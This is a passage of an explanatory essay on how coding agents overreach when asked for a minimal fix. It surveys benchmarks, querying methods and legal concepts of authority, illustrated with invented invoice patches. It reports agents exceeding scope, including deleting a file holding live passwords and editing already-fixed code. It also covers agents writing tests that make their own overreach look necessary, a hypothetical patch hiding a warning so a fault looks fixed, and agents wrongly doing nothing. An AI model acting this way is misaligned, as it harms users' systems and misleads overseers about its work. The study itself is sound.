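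On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did. This comparison is a little unfair because it includes the agents' tests but only the source part of the developers' patches. The ratio was 1.09 without test files and 0.86 for code alone. Goel and colleagues call an edit extra if it is in a test file or if the tests still pass without it. Of the agents' extra edits, 61 percent were tests, 13 percent documentation and 21 percent code.

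Many of the extra tests were useful. When Goel and colleagues inserted small bugs into the patched code, the agents' tests caught 68.1 percent of them, while the existing tests in the same files caught 45.6 percent. A maintainer could be glad to have the extra tests, even though a clerk who asked for the smallest possible change may not want them.

The agents' code was about as necessary as the developers'. The average score for code blocks was 0.887 for agents and 0.864 for developers. Eleven of the 18 models scored higher than the developers, and three, all versions of Gemini Flash, scored lower. On DeepSWE, the average was 0.797 for agents and 0.785 for developers. Code made up 58 percent of the extra edits there.

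These averages are inflated by patches with only one code block, which always score 1 because undoing that block removes the fix. Half of the developers' patches had only one block. Among patches with several blocks, developers averaged 0.729 and agents about 0.75. The comparison hardly changes, but roughly a quarter of the average patch with several blocks was unnecessary by this test.

Models that solve the same number of tasks can add very different amounts of unnecessary code. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash both solved about 81 percent of the SWE-bench Verified issues, but Sonnet left 0.34 unnecessary code blocks per task and Gemini left 1.23. Agents wrote 83 percent of the unnecessary code while building the fix itself, and debugging leftovers were rare in all the patches, so a tool that deleted forgotten debugging messages would remove little of it.

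### Why a stronger oracle reverses the comparison

The tests for an issue don't cover everything a patch does. Goel and colleagues therefore had a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, write extra inputs for code blocks that had seemed unnecessary. They ran these inputs on three versions of the program: one with the agent's full patch, one without the block in question, and one with the developers' patch. The results for 3,559 blocks were:

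| Effect of undoing the block | Share of blocks |
|---|---|
| Behavior changes, and the developers' version behaves like the full patch | 35.5% |
| Behavior changes, and the developers' version behaves like the patch without the block | 44.6% |
| Behavior changes, but the comparison with the developers' version is mixed or matches neither | 8.5% |
| No difference on any of the inputs | 11.5% |

The 44.6 percent are unrequested changes in behavior that the developers' fix for the same fault did not make, such as patch B's handling of negative amounts. Only about one removable block in nine had no detectable effect, so a reviewer can't assume that code is harmless just because the tests pass without it.

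Under the stronger oracle, a block also counts as necessary if it changes behavior in the same way as the developers' patch. This raised the developers' average from 0.864 to 0.970 and the agents' average from 0.887 to 0.925, so the agents went from 2.3 percentage points ahead to 4.5 behind.

The method partly causes the reversal, because developers' code naturally behaves like the developers' patch. Goel and colleagues reclassified as necessary 84 percent of the developers' removable blocks they checked, compared with 35.5 percent of the agents'. If every change in behavior counts as necessary, whoever made it, the agents are ahead again by 0.8 points. The result is therefore poor evidence that agents write more useless code than people do, but better evidence that they more often alter behavior the developers left alone, which is the more serious fault when the instruction is to change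 as little as possible.

### Removing the extra code automatically

In ordinary use, an agent has neither the benchmark's tests nor a developer's patch to check its own patch against. Goel and colleagues tried two ways of cleaning up a patch without them. In a self-audit, the model had to justify each part of its patch and drop the rest. In test-based pruning, a program undid each block of the patch and left it out if the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests still passed. They judged both methods with the stronger oracle.

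| | Self-audit | Test-based pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Share of removed blocks that were unnecessary | 65.7% | 46.3% |
| Share of unnecessary blocks removed | 35.5% | 67.3% |
| Patches that still worked afterwards | 98.2% | 89.1% |

The two columns cover different sets of patches, because pruning was possible for only 2,495 of them. Pruning finds about twice as much unnecessary code, but more than half of what it removes was necessary, and it breaks about one working patch in nine. Most of these mistakes involved behavior that neither set of tests covered.

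The self-audit is safer but leaves most unnecessary code in place. It is somewhat selective, since among the blocks that the benchmark's tests did not require, models dropped 40.5 percent of those that made unrequested changes and only 14.7 percent of those that matched the developers' behavior. Stopping the agent as soon as its own tests passed barely helped, because it had already written most of the unnecessary code by then.

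For an agent repairing invoices, a tidier patch would not be worth breaking one fix in nine. It would be more sensible to use pruning to list doubtful blocks and have a reviewer decide which to remove.

### What the tests leave out

A change that no test requires may still be wanted. The tests in SWE-bench Verified did not require 33 percent of the code blocks in the developers' patches. On SWE-bench Pro, which has larger tasks, the developers' patches averaged only about 0.5. Some of that code may have been unnecessary, but the developers presumably had reasons for much of it that the tests didn't cover.

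Tests can also accept a wrong fix, and shortening the patch doesn't correct this. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues examined two older repair tools on 998 faulty versions of small student programs. Each program had two independent sets of tests, one for making the patch and one for judging it. The patches often broke behavior that the first set did not cover, and trimming them did not reduce the damage. *Angelix* describes a similar problem with a later tool, SPR. Many of its repairs passed the tests but deleted some of the program's functionality.

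This seems to conflict with the results for DirectFix, whose simpler repairs broke less. The results may differ because DirectFix searches for the simplest repair from the start, while trimming only shortens a patch that a tool has already found. If that patch passes the tests for the wrong reason, the shorter version probably will too.

Faulty tests distort the results of the removal method in both directions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some tests reject valid fixes because they require details that the task never mentioned, so an arbitrary detail of a patch can look necessary. Other tests check too little and let incomplete fixes pass, so an important part of a patch can look unnecessary.

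Removing parts of a patch also can't show whether it is missing something. If programmers had copied the faulty loop elsewhere, a patch that corrected only the copy that the tests check would still be 1-minimal.

Human reviewers apply standards that tests don't cover. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects review 296 patches by five AI models and 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch. The maintainers approved only 68 percent of the human patches. Even after METR adjusted for this inconsistency, they would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

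Some of the rejected patches were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or failed to solve the problem. A removal test might have caught some of the verbosity, but it would have missed a patch that did not solve the problem.

The study probably understates how well the models would do in practice. Each model had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, which a human developer would normally have. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the figure of one half may no longer hold. But the study shows that passing the tests and being acceptable to a maintainer are quite different standards, and the removal method relies on the tests.

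### Patches A, B and C

Suppose the invoicing function has 400 tokens, and the only test checks that the order worth 75 euros produces an invoice for 75 euros. Patch A deletes two tokens, the minus sign and the 1. Patch B also adds a check of 18 tokens near the top of the function, well away from the loop. Patch C adds a line that loads the new library and replaces 300 tokens of the function. With these invented numbers, the two measures give:

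| | Excess edit distance | Share of blocks that are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 0 | 1 of 1 |
| Patch B | 0.04 | 1 of 2 |
| Patch C | About 0.75 | 2 of 2 |

Undoing patch A's only block brings the fault back. In patch B, the test fails without the correction but passes without the check for negative amounts, so the check can be removed. In patch C, the new function can't run without the line that loads the library, and putting the old function back brings back the fault. Both of the patch's blocks are therefore necessary, although a one-line repair would have been possible.

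Patch B scores almost perfectly on excess edit distance, but the removal test reveals its problem. Patch C scores very badly on excess edit distance and perfectly on the removal test. A firm that cares about both refunds and readable code would need both measures, and it can compute excess edit distance only if somebody has already thought of patch A.

The removal result also depends on where the changes are placed. If the agent had put the check directly above the loop, the two changes would form one block and patch B would score 1. Dividing the patch into single lines would avoid that, but removing just one line often leaves code that doesn't run, so many lines would look necessary whether or not the fix needed them.

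The tests matter even more than the division into blocks:

- **No test for the last line.** Undoing patch A changes no test result, so the repair itself looks unnecessary. The agent should first write a test that fails on the faulty program. Agents rarely leave evidence of having done so. Among the patches with new or changed tests that Goel and colleagues examined, only 8.7 percent had a test that failed before the fix and passed afterwards.
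- **A test for refunds.** Patch B fails before anyone has to take it apart.
- **A test that the agent wrote for its own check.** If this test expects the program to reject negative amounts, undoing the check makes it fail, and patch B scores 2 of 2. The agent has made its own overreach look necessary. In patches that contained both test edits and unnecessary code, 37.8 percent of the test edits referred to something found only in the unnecessary code.

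The agent could avoid that problem by judging the patch only with tests that existed before the agent started work, plus one for the fault the clerk reported. Rerunning saved orders that include a refund would also expose the check, even if no test covers refunds.

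## Holding back and asking when the scope is unclear

Removing parts of a patch reveals an unrequested change only after an agent has made it. An agent could avoid many such changes by leaving alone whatever it has no permission to touch, and by asking the user when this hinders a good repair. But every question takes the user's time, so the agent has to choose which ones to ask.

### Free, locked and unknown features

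In 2018, Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, worked out how an agent could make that choice. They describe the world as a list of features, such as whether a door is open or a carpet is clean. The agent sorts them into three groups:

- **Free** features are ones that the user doesn't mind the agent changing.
- **Locked** features are ones that the agent must never change.
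- **Unknown** features could be either, as far as the agent knows.

The agent treats an unknown feature as locked until the user says it is free, and carries out the best plan that changes only free features.

In the invoicing program, the missing last line is free, because the clerk asked the agent to restore it. The firm's order records are presumably locked. The treatment of negative amounts, the choice of library, the invoice format and the rule that triggers the warning are unknown. Patch A changes none of these, so the agent can go ahead without asking. Each of the other patches changes at least one of them and would need permission.

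This rules out patch B even if the agent doesn't know why anyone would enter a negative amount. An impact measure would need an estimate of how well refunds work after the patch, but here not knowing is reason enough to leave them alone. The agent still has to recognize that adding a check changes how the program treats negative amounts. Zhang and colleagues assume that the agent has a complete list of features and knows how every action affects them, which is a strong assumption for a real program.

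Holding back becomes costly when the best repair without permission is a clumsy one. Suppose the faulty loop is in a module that several of the firm's programs share. The agent can think of three repairs, with invented values out of 10:

| Repair | Unknown feature it changes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the loop in the shared module | The shared module | 10 |
| Switch to a library that has its own loop | The library | 7 |
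| Leave the loop alone and add the last line afterwards | None | 4 |

The agent first works out which features are worth asking about:

1. It supposes that every unknown feature is free. The best repair is then to correct the shared module, so the module is relevant.
2. It supposes that the module is locked. The best repair is then to switch libraries, so the library is relevant too.
3. It supposes that both are locked. The best repair is then to add the line afterwards, which changes nothing unknown, so the search ends.

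The agent does not ask the clerk about negative amounts or the invoice format. No answer would give it a reason to change either one for this repair, so asking would waste the clerk's time.

Zhang and colleagues then suppose that the agent may interrupt the user only once and ask about a limited number of features. They reject asking about everything as "unbearably tedious". For each possible question, the agent calculates its maximum regret:

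maximum regret = largest possible value of (result after the best other question − result after this question)

The calculation covers every combination of features that might be free. Suppose the agent can ask about one feature. If it asks about the module, its worst-case regret is 7 − 4 = 3, which occurs when the module is locked but the library is free. If it asks about the library, its worst-case regret is 10 − 4 = 6, which occurs when the library is locked but the module is free. The agent therefore asks about the module. If the clerk says no, the agent adds the last line, even though the clerk might have allowed the new library.

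Maximum regret does not depend on how likely each answer is. If the firm almost never lets anyone change the shared module, a question about the library might be more useful on average. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that included these probabilities. Their method still chose better questions than a simpler greedy one, except when users were nearly certain to say yes or nearly certain to say no.

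The method was tested on 1,500 random floor plans, where a robot had to reach a switch and didn't know which of ten carpets it was allowed to dirty. The method always found a question as good as the one from an exhaustive search, and found it much faster when the question could cover several carpets. Its advantage over simpler methods was largest when many carpets were relevant and the robot could ask about only a few.

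Zhang and colleagues also suggest a more limited permission, which lets the agent change a feature as long as the feature is restored by the end. They call such features revertible. This would deal with the open front door that caused trouble for the stepwise baseline, since the agent could open the door but would have to close it again. Likewise, an agent repairing the invoicing program could pause the nightly mailing if it restarted it afterwards.

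A permission of this kind can also make a question unnecessary. In one of their experiments, the robot could close a door behind it by taking one extra step. It had very little to gain from asking whether the door could stay open, so it was better to ask about a carpet.

### When the agent knows no safe repair

The 2018 method starts from a plan the agent already knows is safe, but sometimes there is no such plan. For example, the sales report described earlier reads the invoices and adds the missing line itself, so patch A would make its totals too high. If the agent doesn't know whether it may change those totals, it must ask before using even patch A.

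Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, extended the approach to this situation. The agent estimates how likely the user is to allow each change, then asks about one feature at a time. It stops when it has found a safe plan or proved that none exists. If none exists, it tells the user it can't reach the goal safely.

The order in which an agent asks for permission affects how many questions it needs. Suppose two repairs would work. Both change the sales totals, but one also changes the report's code and the other adds a field to the invoice. In an example with the same structure, Zhang and colleagues put the chance of permission at 50 percent for the shared change and 60 percent for each of the others. An agent that starts with one of the likelier changes asks 2.24 questions on average. An agent that starts with the shared change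 asks 1.7, because a "no" rules out both repairs.

Calculating the best order of questions takes too long when there are many unknown features. With 14 carpets, the calculation took about 41 seconds per question. Two quicker methods needed almost the same number of questions.

Both papers assume that the user understands the question and answers it correctly, but this depends on how the agent words it. A clerk might well say yes to "May I add input validation?" and no to "May I make the program reject negative amounts?", although both questions describe patch B. The agent should therefore ask about the effect the clerk would notice.

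### When nothing needs fixing

Sometimes the agent should change nothing. If the clerk sent the request yesterday, a colleague may have already corrected the loop this morning. Out-of-date requests are common in software projects, and one study found that duplicates can make up as much as 49 percent of bug reports.

In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents notice when a bug has already been fixed. Their benchmark, FixedBench, has 200 issues from SWE-bench Verified. For each issue, they applied the developers' fix and then gave the agent the original bug report. The agent passed if it left the working code alone, though it could add tests, comments or documentation.

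Five models changed the code anyway in 35 to 65 percent of cases, even though the fix was visible as the latest entry in the project's history and the software was ready to run. Gloaguen and colleagues then varied the instructions for two of the models. The table shows the share of cases in which the agent correctly left the code alone.

| Instruction added to the bug report | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
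|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the issue | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the fault, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the fault; if it is gone, report that and change nothing | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Telling the agents to reproduce the fault (make it happen again) to see whether it was still there helped only when they were also told that they could stop. Sonnet recognized that the fault was gone about equally often under both instructions, in 79.5 and 81.0 percent of cases, but it edited the code anyway more often when it hadn't been told that "no change" was an acceptable result.

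More reasoning made little difference. GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone in 61.5 percent of cases at its lowest reasoning setting and 65.8 percent at its highest, a gap that could be due to chance. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that the habit of editing comes from training, because most training tasks require a patch. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

Evidence in the project helped Sonnet somewhat. It had checked the project's history about twice as often in runs where it left the code alone as in runs where it made unneeded edits. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed the history and made the agent install the software itself, Sonnet's success rate fell from 65.0 to 50.0 percent. When they instead added a test for the repaired fault, the rate rose to 72.7 percent.

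The instruction that allowed no change did not make the agents worse at ordinary repairs. Given the original faulty code, Sonnet fixed about 72 percent of the issues with or without it. The trouble came when somebody had already tried to fix the fault and failed. For 150 issues, Gloaguen and colleagues applied a wrong patch from a weaker model, so that the code still needed work:

| | Sonnet 4.6, bug report only | Sonnet 4.6, told it may stop | GPT-5.4 mini, bug report only | GPT-5.4 mini, told it may stop |
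|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly left the code alone | 70.7% | 81.3% | 77.3% | 93.6% |
| Repaired the fault | 8.7% | 6.0% | 5.3% | 2.9% |

These were difficult issues, and the two models solved only about a quarter of them even without the wrong patch. The fall in repairs is also small enough that it could be due to chance. The rise in cases where the models wrongly did nothing is clearer, and it means that the same sentence can prevent overreach in one program and lead to too little repair in another.

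Patch E shows how this could happen. Suppose an earlier agent has hidden the warning, and the clerk asks another agent to fix the invoices. If the new agent tries to reproduce the fault by looking for the warning, it will find none and report that the program works, but if it compares the invoice with the order, it will see that 10 euros are missing. An agent should therefore report "no change needed" only if the program passes the same test the agent would use to accept a repair.

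### Declared and inferred limits

An agent making a repair has to work out how far it may go. Qu and colleagues built OverEager-Gen to measure how often coding agents do more than an ordinary request authorizes. The resulting benchmark has 500 tasks, each of which an agent can complete without crossing a boundary. They ran about 7,500 attempts with four products and six models, and counted an attempt as overeager if it included any action the task's designers had marked as out of scope.

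In one task, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder with five files. Two are rubbish and two belong to the project. The fifth looks like an old settings file, but it holds the only copy of the passwords for the live system. A cautious agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest, but Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 deleted all five.

To measure the effect of stating the scope, Qu and colleagues gave Claude Code 76 tasks in two versions. One included a section on what the user had consented to. The other left that section out but was otherwise identical. The rates of out-of-scope actions were:

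| Model inside Claude Code | Scope stated | Scope not stated |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

This is good evidence that a statement of scope can matter, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the tasks. Qu and colleagues chose these 76 tasks by hand. In the full benchmark, where the wording, files and other details also varied, the gap between tasks with and without an explicit limit shrank to 2.6 percentage points for GLM-4.6 and 3.1 for MiniMax, which could be chance. Results on the smaller set were also unstable, as MiniMax's rate without the statement was 21.1 percent with one random seed and 6.6 percent with another.

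If a test's prompt lists what is off-limits, the agent only has to check each planned action against the list. Without a list, it has to notice that a file might matter to somebody, work out why, and decide whether a request to "tidy up" covers it. A benchmark that states every limit would give a high score to an agent that is good at checking but poor at noticing, even though users rarely write such lists.

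For the same reason, a firm can't rely entirely on declared limits. The clerk could have written "don't touch refunds", and an agent that follows instructions would then have rejected patch B. But the clerk would have had to think of refunds in advance, which is the hardest part of the agent's job. A general instruction, such as "leave everything else as it is, and ask if you can't", covers more cases, though the agent must still recognize what counts as a change. MiniMax still took out-of-scope actions in 10.1 percent of the full benchmark's tasks that stated explicit limits.

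The choice of product made a larger difference. Three models ran in all four products:

| Product | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |

Qu and colleagues classify OpenHands as a product that asks before continuing and the other three as permissive. OpenHands had by far the lowest rates and completed slightly more tasks than the others, so caution had no obvious downside in this test, though the completion rate doesn't include the time a user would spend answering questions. The products also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show that asking alone made OpenHands safer.

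The rates also depend on what counts as out of scope. Two reviewers checked 50 attempts, including 25 that the automatic rules had flagged. The reviewers agreed with 19 of the flags and found no overeager attempts among the other 25. The six disputed cases all came from one type of task.

A follow-up study, *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), reversed the ranking of the products. It steered 10,000 attempts toward the tasks most likely to trigger overeager behavior in each agent, and also counted any file that the agent added or deleted unasked. It found overeager behavior in 19.5 percent of attempts overall and 36.2 percent of those with OpenHands. These rates are higher than ordinary use would produce, and the broader check can flag a harmless temporary file. But because the ranking reversed, it is hard to recommend a product from either benchmark, or to conclude that a product that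 often asks will stay within its scope.

### What developers publish about scope

Developers also try to settle some of these questions in writing. OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand people's intentions and values so they can use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

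The new version has no simple rule for a minimal fix, but several of its principles apply to one. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes most of them:

- **Scope:** The model should use earlier conversations, memories and other context as evidence of what people want. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within both.
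- **Side effects:** The model should take account of the foreseeable consequences of its actions and the circumstances of the people they affect.
- **Reporting:** The model should be truthful about what it knows, what it has done and what it is unsure about.

KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that a new section on human oversight in OpenAI's Model Spec says the model should make errors and risks visible and should not get around monitoring, correction or shutdown. In the 2025 version, OpenAI had already listed expressing uncertainty, staying within bounds and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves as ways to limit the damage from mistakes.

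Together, these principles favor reporting a further problem over fixing it unasked. Suppose the agent correcting the loop notices that the program also rounds sales tax wrongly. If it corrects both, the clerk gets new tax amounts she or he didn't ask for, and the firm's accountant may have to explain the difference. If it corrects only the loop and mentions the rounding, the firm loses little and can decide what to do. The exception is a second fault that keeps the first repair from working, because the clerk's request implicitly covers it too.

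Agents often don't behave this way. Gloaguen and colleagues found that in 87.1 percent of the FixedBench runs where Sonnet edited code that already worked, it had fixed a problem other than the reported one. The exact figure is uncertain because a language model categorized the runs, and its labels agreed only fairly well with human judgments.

General principles also don't settle the hard cases. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have answers too obvious to teach a model how to handle difficult cases. Patch B would be an easy example if the clerk had mentioned refunds. Patch C is harder because people could disagree about what the clerk intended.

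*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the values and behavior Anthropic intends for its Claude models. Anthropic uses the document in training and treats it as the final authority on its vision for Claude, so all its other guidance should be consistent with it. Anthropic also warns that Claude might not always live up to these ideals. OpenAI similarly says that its own models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as quoted by KIberblick.

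Differences between products are another reason not to treat such documents as a description of what an agent will do. In OverEager-Gen, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of out-of-scope actions ranged from 1.1 percent in OpenHands to 27.7 percent in Claude Code. Any rules the model had learned were the same in both, but the products around it differed, including in when they stop to ask.

### The costs of asking and waiting

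Whether a question is worth asking depends on the chance that the change is unwanted, the harm an unwanted change would do and the time the question takes. Suppose the clerk needs two minutes to answer a question, and an unwanted change wastes four hours of the firm's time. Asking then saves time on average, compared with making the change without asking, if the chance that the change is unwanted is above 2/240, or about 0.8 percent. By this calculation, an agent should ask about almost anything it isn't sure of.

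The calculation assumes that the clerk reads every question. If the clerk approves half of them without reading, each question prevents only half as much harm, and the threshold rises to about 1.7 percent. The clerk also probably reads a smaller share as the number of questions grows. If an agent asks 40 times a day about file names and comments, the clerk is more likely to approve a change that rejects negative amounts without noticing it.

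Approving an agent's request without reading it can be worse than giving no approval. If the agent had added a check without asking, a reviewer could call it overreach. Once a clerk has clicked "yes", the record shows an authorized change, and a reviewer may not look at it again. A firm can reduce this risk by requiring the agent to ask its questions in one batch and state the consequence in each.

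Often the agent doesn't need to ask. The invoices will be correct without a check on negative amounts, so the agent can leave the check out and suggest it in its report. The clerk can read the suggestion in a few seconds and ignore it without harm. A question is useful mainly when leaving something alone would make the requested repair worse, which is also how Zhang and colleagues decide whether a feature is relevant.

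Waiting for an answer is itself harmful when the fault is doing damage. Suppose the firm will send 400 invoices tonight and the clerk has gone home. If patch A is enough, the agent should apply it, because that is what the clerk asked for. If the loop is in the shared module, the agent could correct the module without permission, let 400 wrong invoices go out, or pause the mailing until morning. The most cautious option is not automatically safe here, although Overman and Bayati's adjustable penalty is designed on the assumption that it is.

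Pausing the mailing is probably the best of the three, since the firm can send the invoices a day late but can't take back wrong ones. But the agent may not know, as the firm does, that a large customer pays only invoices that arrive by the end of the month. The firm should therefore decide in advance which temporary steps an agent may take on its own and whom the agent should call before taking any others.

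## Legal and technical tests compared on the same five patches

A firm that wants to decide in advance what its agent may do needs a way to tell a repair from a larger change. Patent law, tax law and computer science offer at least six tests, which give conflicting results for four of the five patches to the invoicing program.

The legal rows in the table are analogies, since nobody would bring a patent or tax case over these patches. They depend on counting the 800-line program as the whole article and assuming that the loop once worked. The impact scores measure the change from a working program across three goals: issuing refunds, feeding the tax export and printing in the old format. The removal test checks only that the 75-euro order produces a 75-euro invoice.

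| Test | A: corrects the loop | B: also rejects negative amounts | C: rewrites the function | D: new program and format | E: hides the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Aro*'s new-article rule | Repair | Repair | Repair | New article | No new article |
| *Schütz* factors | Repair | Repair | Open to dispute | New article | No new article |
| US tax tests | Repair | Repair | Open to dispute | Improvement | No improvement |
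| Impact penalty | 0 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Removal of unneeded parts | Nothing to remove | Remove the check | Nothing to remove | Nothing to remove | Fails, as the fault remains |
| Asking when unsure | Go ahead | Get permission | Get permission | Get permission | Get permission |

### Where the tests disagree

**Patch B** passes all three legal tests, although it stops the firm from issuing refunds. Under *Aro* and *Schütz*, a court asks whether somebody has made a new article, and a program that rejects refunds is still the old program. The tax tests depend on whether the work is an improvement, and losing refunds isn't one. Neither a patent owner nor the tax office has any reason to object when people make their own property less useful. The FDA uses a different baseline and compares a repaired medical device with its specifications. A similar rule would exclude patch B if the program's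 specification mentioned refunds.

All three technical tests flag patch B, but the impact penalty does so only if somebody has listed refunds as a goal. The other two can flag the check even if nobody knows what negative amounts are for.

**Patch E** also passes the legal tests. A repairer who fails to fix a machine owes the patent owner nothing, and the machine's owner can usually be relied on to notice that it still doesn't work. Patch E, however, hides the sign that would have shown the clerk that the program was still faulty. Its impact penalty is lower than patch B's, even though patch B restores the missing line. Measured from the faulty program, patch E's penalty would be a perfect 0. Patch E fails the removal test immediately because the invoice still comes to 65 euros.

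The asking rule stops patch E only because the patch touches the warning. An empty patch would pass that rule and all three legal tests, so a firm that adopts any of them still needs a separate check that the repair worked.

**Patch C** divides even the legal tests. Under *Aro* it is a repair, since the program as a whole was not spent and the importance of the replaced part doesn't matter. The five *Schütz* factors point in different directions:

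- A programmer can take the function out and put another in, which favors repair.
- The agent did no other work on the program, which also favors repair.
- The function does what the program exists to do, so it is closely connected with the central idea. This favors making.
- It doesn't wear out sooner than the rest of the program, which also favors making.
- It has 5 percent of the program's lines but does all of the invoicing, so either side could claim the factor about the main component.

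The tax tests lead to much the same dispute, because replacing a major component counts as restoration and somebody has to decide whether the function is a major component.

The technical tests give different results because they are designed to protect different things. The impact penalty covers what the firm can do with the program, which patch C leaves as it should be. The removal test covers parts that the new solution doesn't need, and patch C has none. Only the asking rule allows that the choice of library could matter in itself. The right answer depends on whether the person who gave the instruction has to maintain the code, which none of the six tests takes into account.

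**Patch D** fails every test except the removal test. If a reviewer undoes the replacement, the old program and its fault come back, so the replacement looks necessary. The removal test can reveal an unneeded addition to a solution, but not that the whole solution is far larger than the fault.

Patch A needs no permission, so an agent following the asking rule would use it. The rule therefore has the best results in the table, provided the agent recognizes what each patch changes.

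### The case for borrowing from law

The law has more to offer an agent than the legal tests in the table, which accept two patches that any clerk would reject. Those tests come from patent and tax law, which don't deal with one person carrying out another's instructions. Agency law governs people who act on behalf of someone else, whom lawyers call the principal, and it has dealt with incomplete instructions for centuries.

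Boeglin (2026) argues in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* that earlier commentators treated the law as an umpire that penalizes AI systems for bad behavior, and largely overlooked that it could also be a coach. Statutes and court decisions contain worked-out answers about what one person should do for another, and an AI system can learn from them even where they don't legally bind it.

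Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, call this field legal alignment and divide it into three approaches. Developers can design an AI system to obey the law, to interpret its instructions using lawyers' methods, or to follow legal structures such as the relationship between principal and agent.

The first approach would not help the clerk much, because none of the five patches is illegal in itself, although patch B could make the firm late in paying refunds it owes. Kolt and colleagues describe legal alignment as a lower bound that complements other methods. For a minimal fix, the other two approaches are more useful.

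Agency law limits what an agent may do through the idea of authority. Much of this law appears in the Restatements of Agency, summaries of American case law by the American Law Institute. As Boeglin sets it out, a human agent has authority to do what it is reasonable to infer that the principal wants, given what the principal has said and done and what the agent knows or should know. Several more specific rules follow:

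- Authority to do something includes whatever is incidental to it, usually goes with it, or is reasonably necessary to accomplish it.
- Permission for particular acts tends to show that the principal did not intend a more general permission.
- An agent who should realize that an instruction has conflicting interpretations ordinarily has no authority to act before clearing them up.
- An agent may have extra authority in an emergency, and a principal can approve an unauthorized act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification.

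These rules separate the patches better than the patent tests do. Writing a test for the last line is incidental to patch A. The check in patch B is neither incidental to restoring the line nor necessary for it. The clerk's request to fix one specific fault also suggests the clerk gave no general permission to make the program more robust. Patch C is reasonably necessary only if correcting the loop would not have worked.

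Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, explain **implied authority**, the part of authority that nobody spells out, with the example of a manager who hands an assistant a document at three in the afternoon. The manager says it is urgent and must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, then picks up the phone. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75.

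The assistant probably had authority to do this. The test is whether the assistant reasonably believed that the manager had consented to such a choice, and the manager stressed urgency and set no price limit. In an earlier paper, *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) add a $100 limit to the example. An assistant who then spends $150 has probably exceeded that authority and would have to pay the extra $50.

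The clerk's "change as little as possible" works like the price limit. A request simply to fix the invoices might have allowed the agent to add a new library. The added words narrow the agent's implied authority but don't eliminate it. Desai and Riedl cite a case in which a court held that authority to recruit workers for a remote chicken-processing plant included arranging their housing and transport. By the same reasoning, if the corrected loop fails because of a second fault, the agent may fix that fault too.

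Contract law helps somewhat with patch C. Boeglin explains that words ordinarily have their generally prevailing meaning, but that technical terms have their technical meaning in a transaction within their field. A request for a minimal fix can therefore mean something different in a code review than it does coming from a clerk. The parties' conduct under the agreement also counts. If the firm had accepted several library changes during earlier repairs without complaint, the agent would have better grounds for making another.

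Courts also read a requirement of reasonableness into agreements. A contract for a robot to move boxes therefore wouldn't have to mention the vase it might knock over, because social and commercial customs already settle that the robot shouldn't break it. But Boeglin points out that a common practice isn't always reasonable. In 1932, for example, a court faulted a tugboat owner for not having a radio aboard, although few tugboats had one. Likewise, coding agents aren't authorized to add unrequested checks just because they often do.

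Kolt (2026) observes in *Governing AI Agents* that instructions to agents are often, if not always, open to interpretation. Drawing on the legal scholar Deborah DeMott, Kolt adds that a principal may leave a gap on purpose, because the agent has better training or because nobody can foresee every problem. The clerk, who doesn't know what a loop bound is, was right not to specify one. A rule that forbade everything the clerk had not mentioned would also rule out patch A.

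### Objections and replies

Patent law defines repair broadly, which protects an article's owner from the patent owner. That definition doesn't suit the firm, which needs to limit what its own repairer can do.

This is a good reason not to use *Aro* as a rule for agents. Patent cases still help describe what happened to a system, such as whether the repairer replaced a part or the whole. Whether the repairer had permission is a question for agency law, under which the repairer has to follow the wishes of the person giving the instruction.

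But agency law doesn't fit software perfectly either. Human agents agree to the relationship and may be liable for exceeding their authority. Desai and Riedl point out that software can't consent and doesn't respond to penalties as a person would. They therefore use agency law to specify which harms to avoid and which goals to meet, and they look for technical ways to satisfy it. If the agent had no access to the code that handles refunds, for instance, it couldn't change that code, so the threat of a lawsuit wouldn't be needed to deter it.

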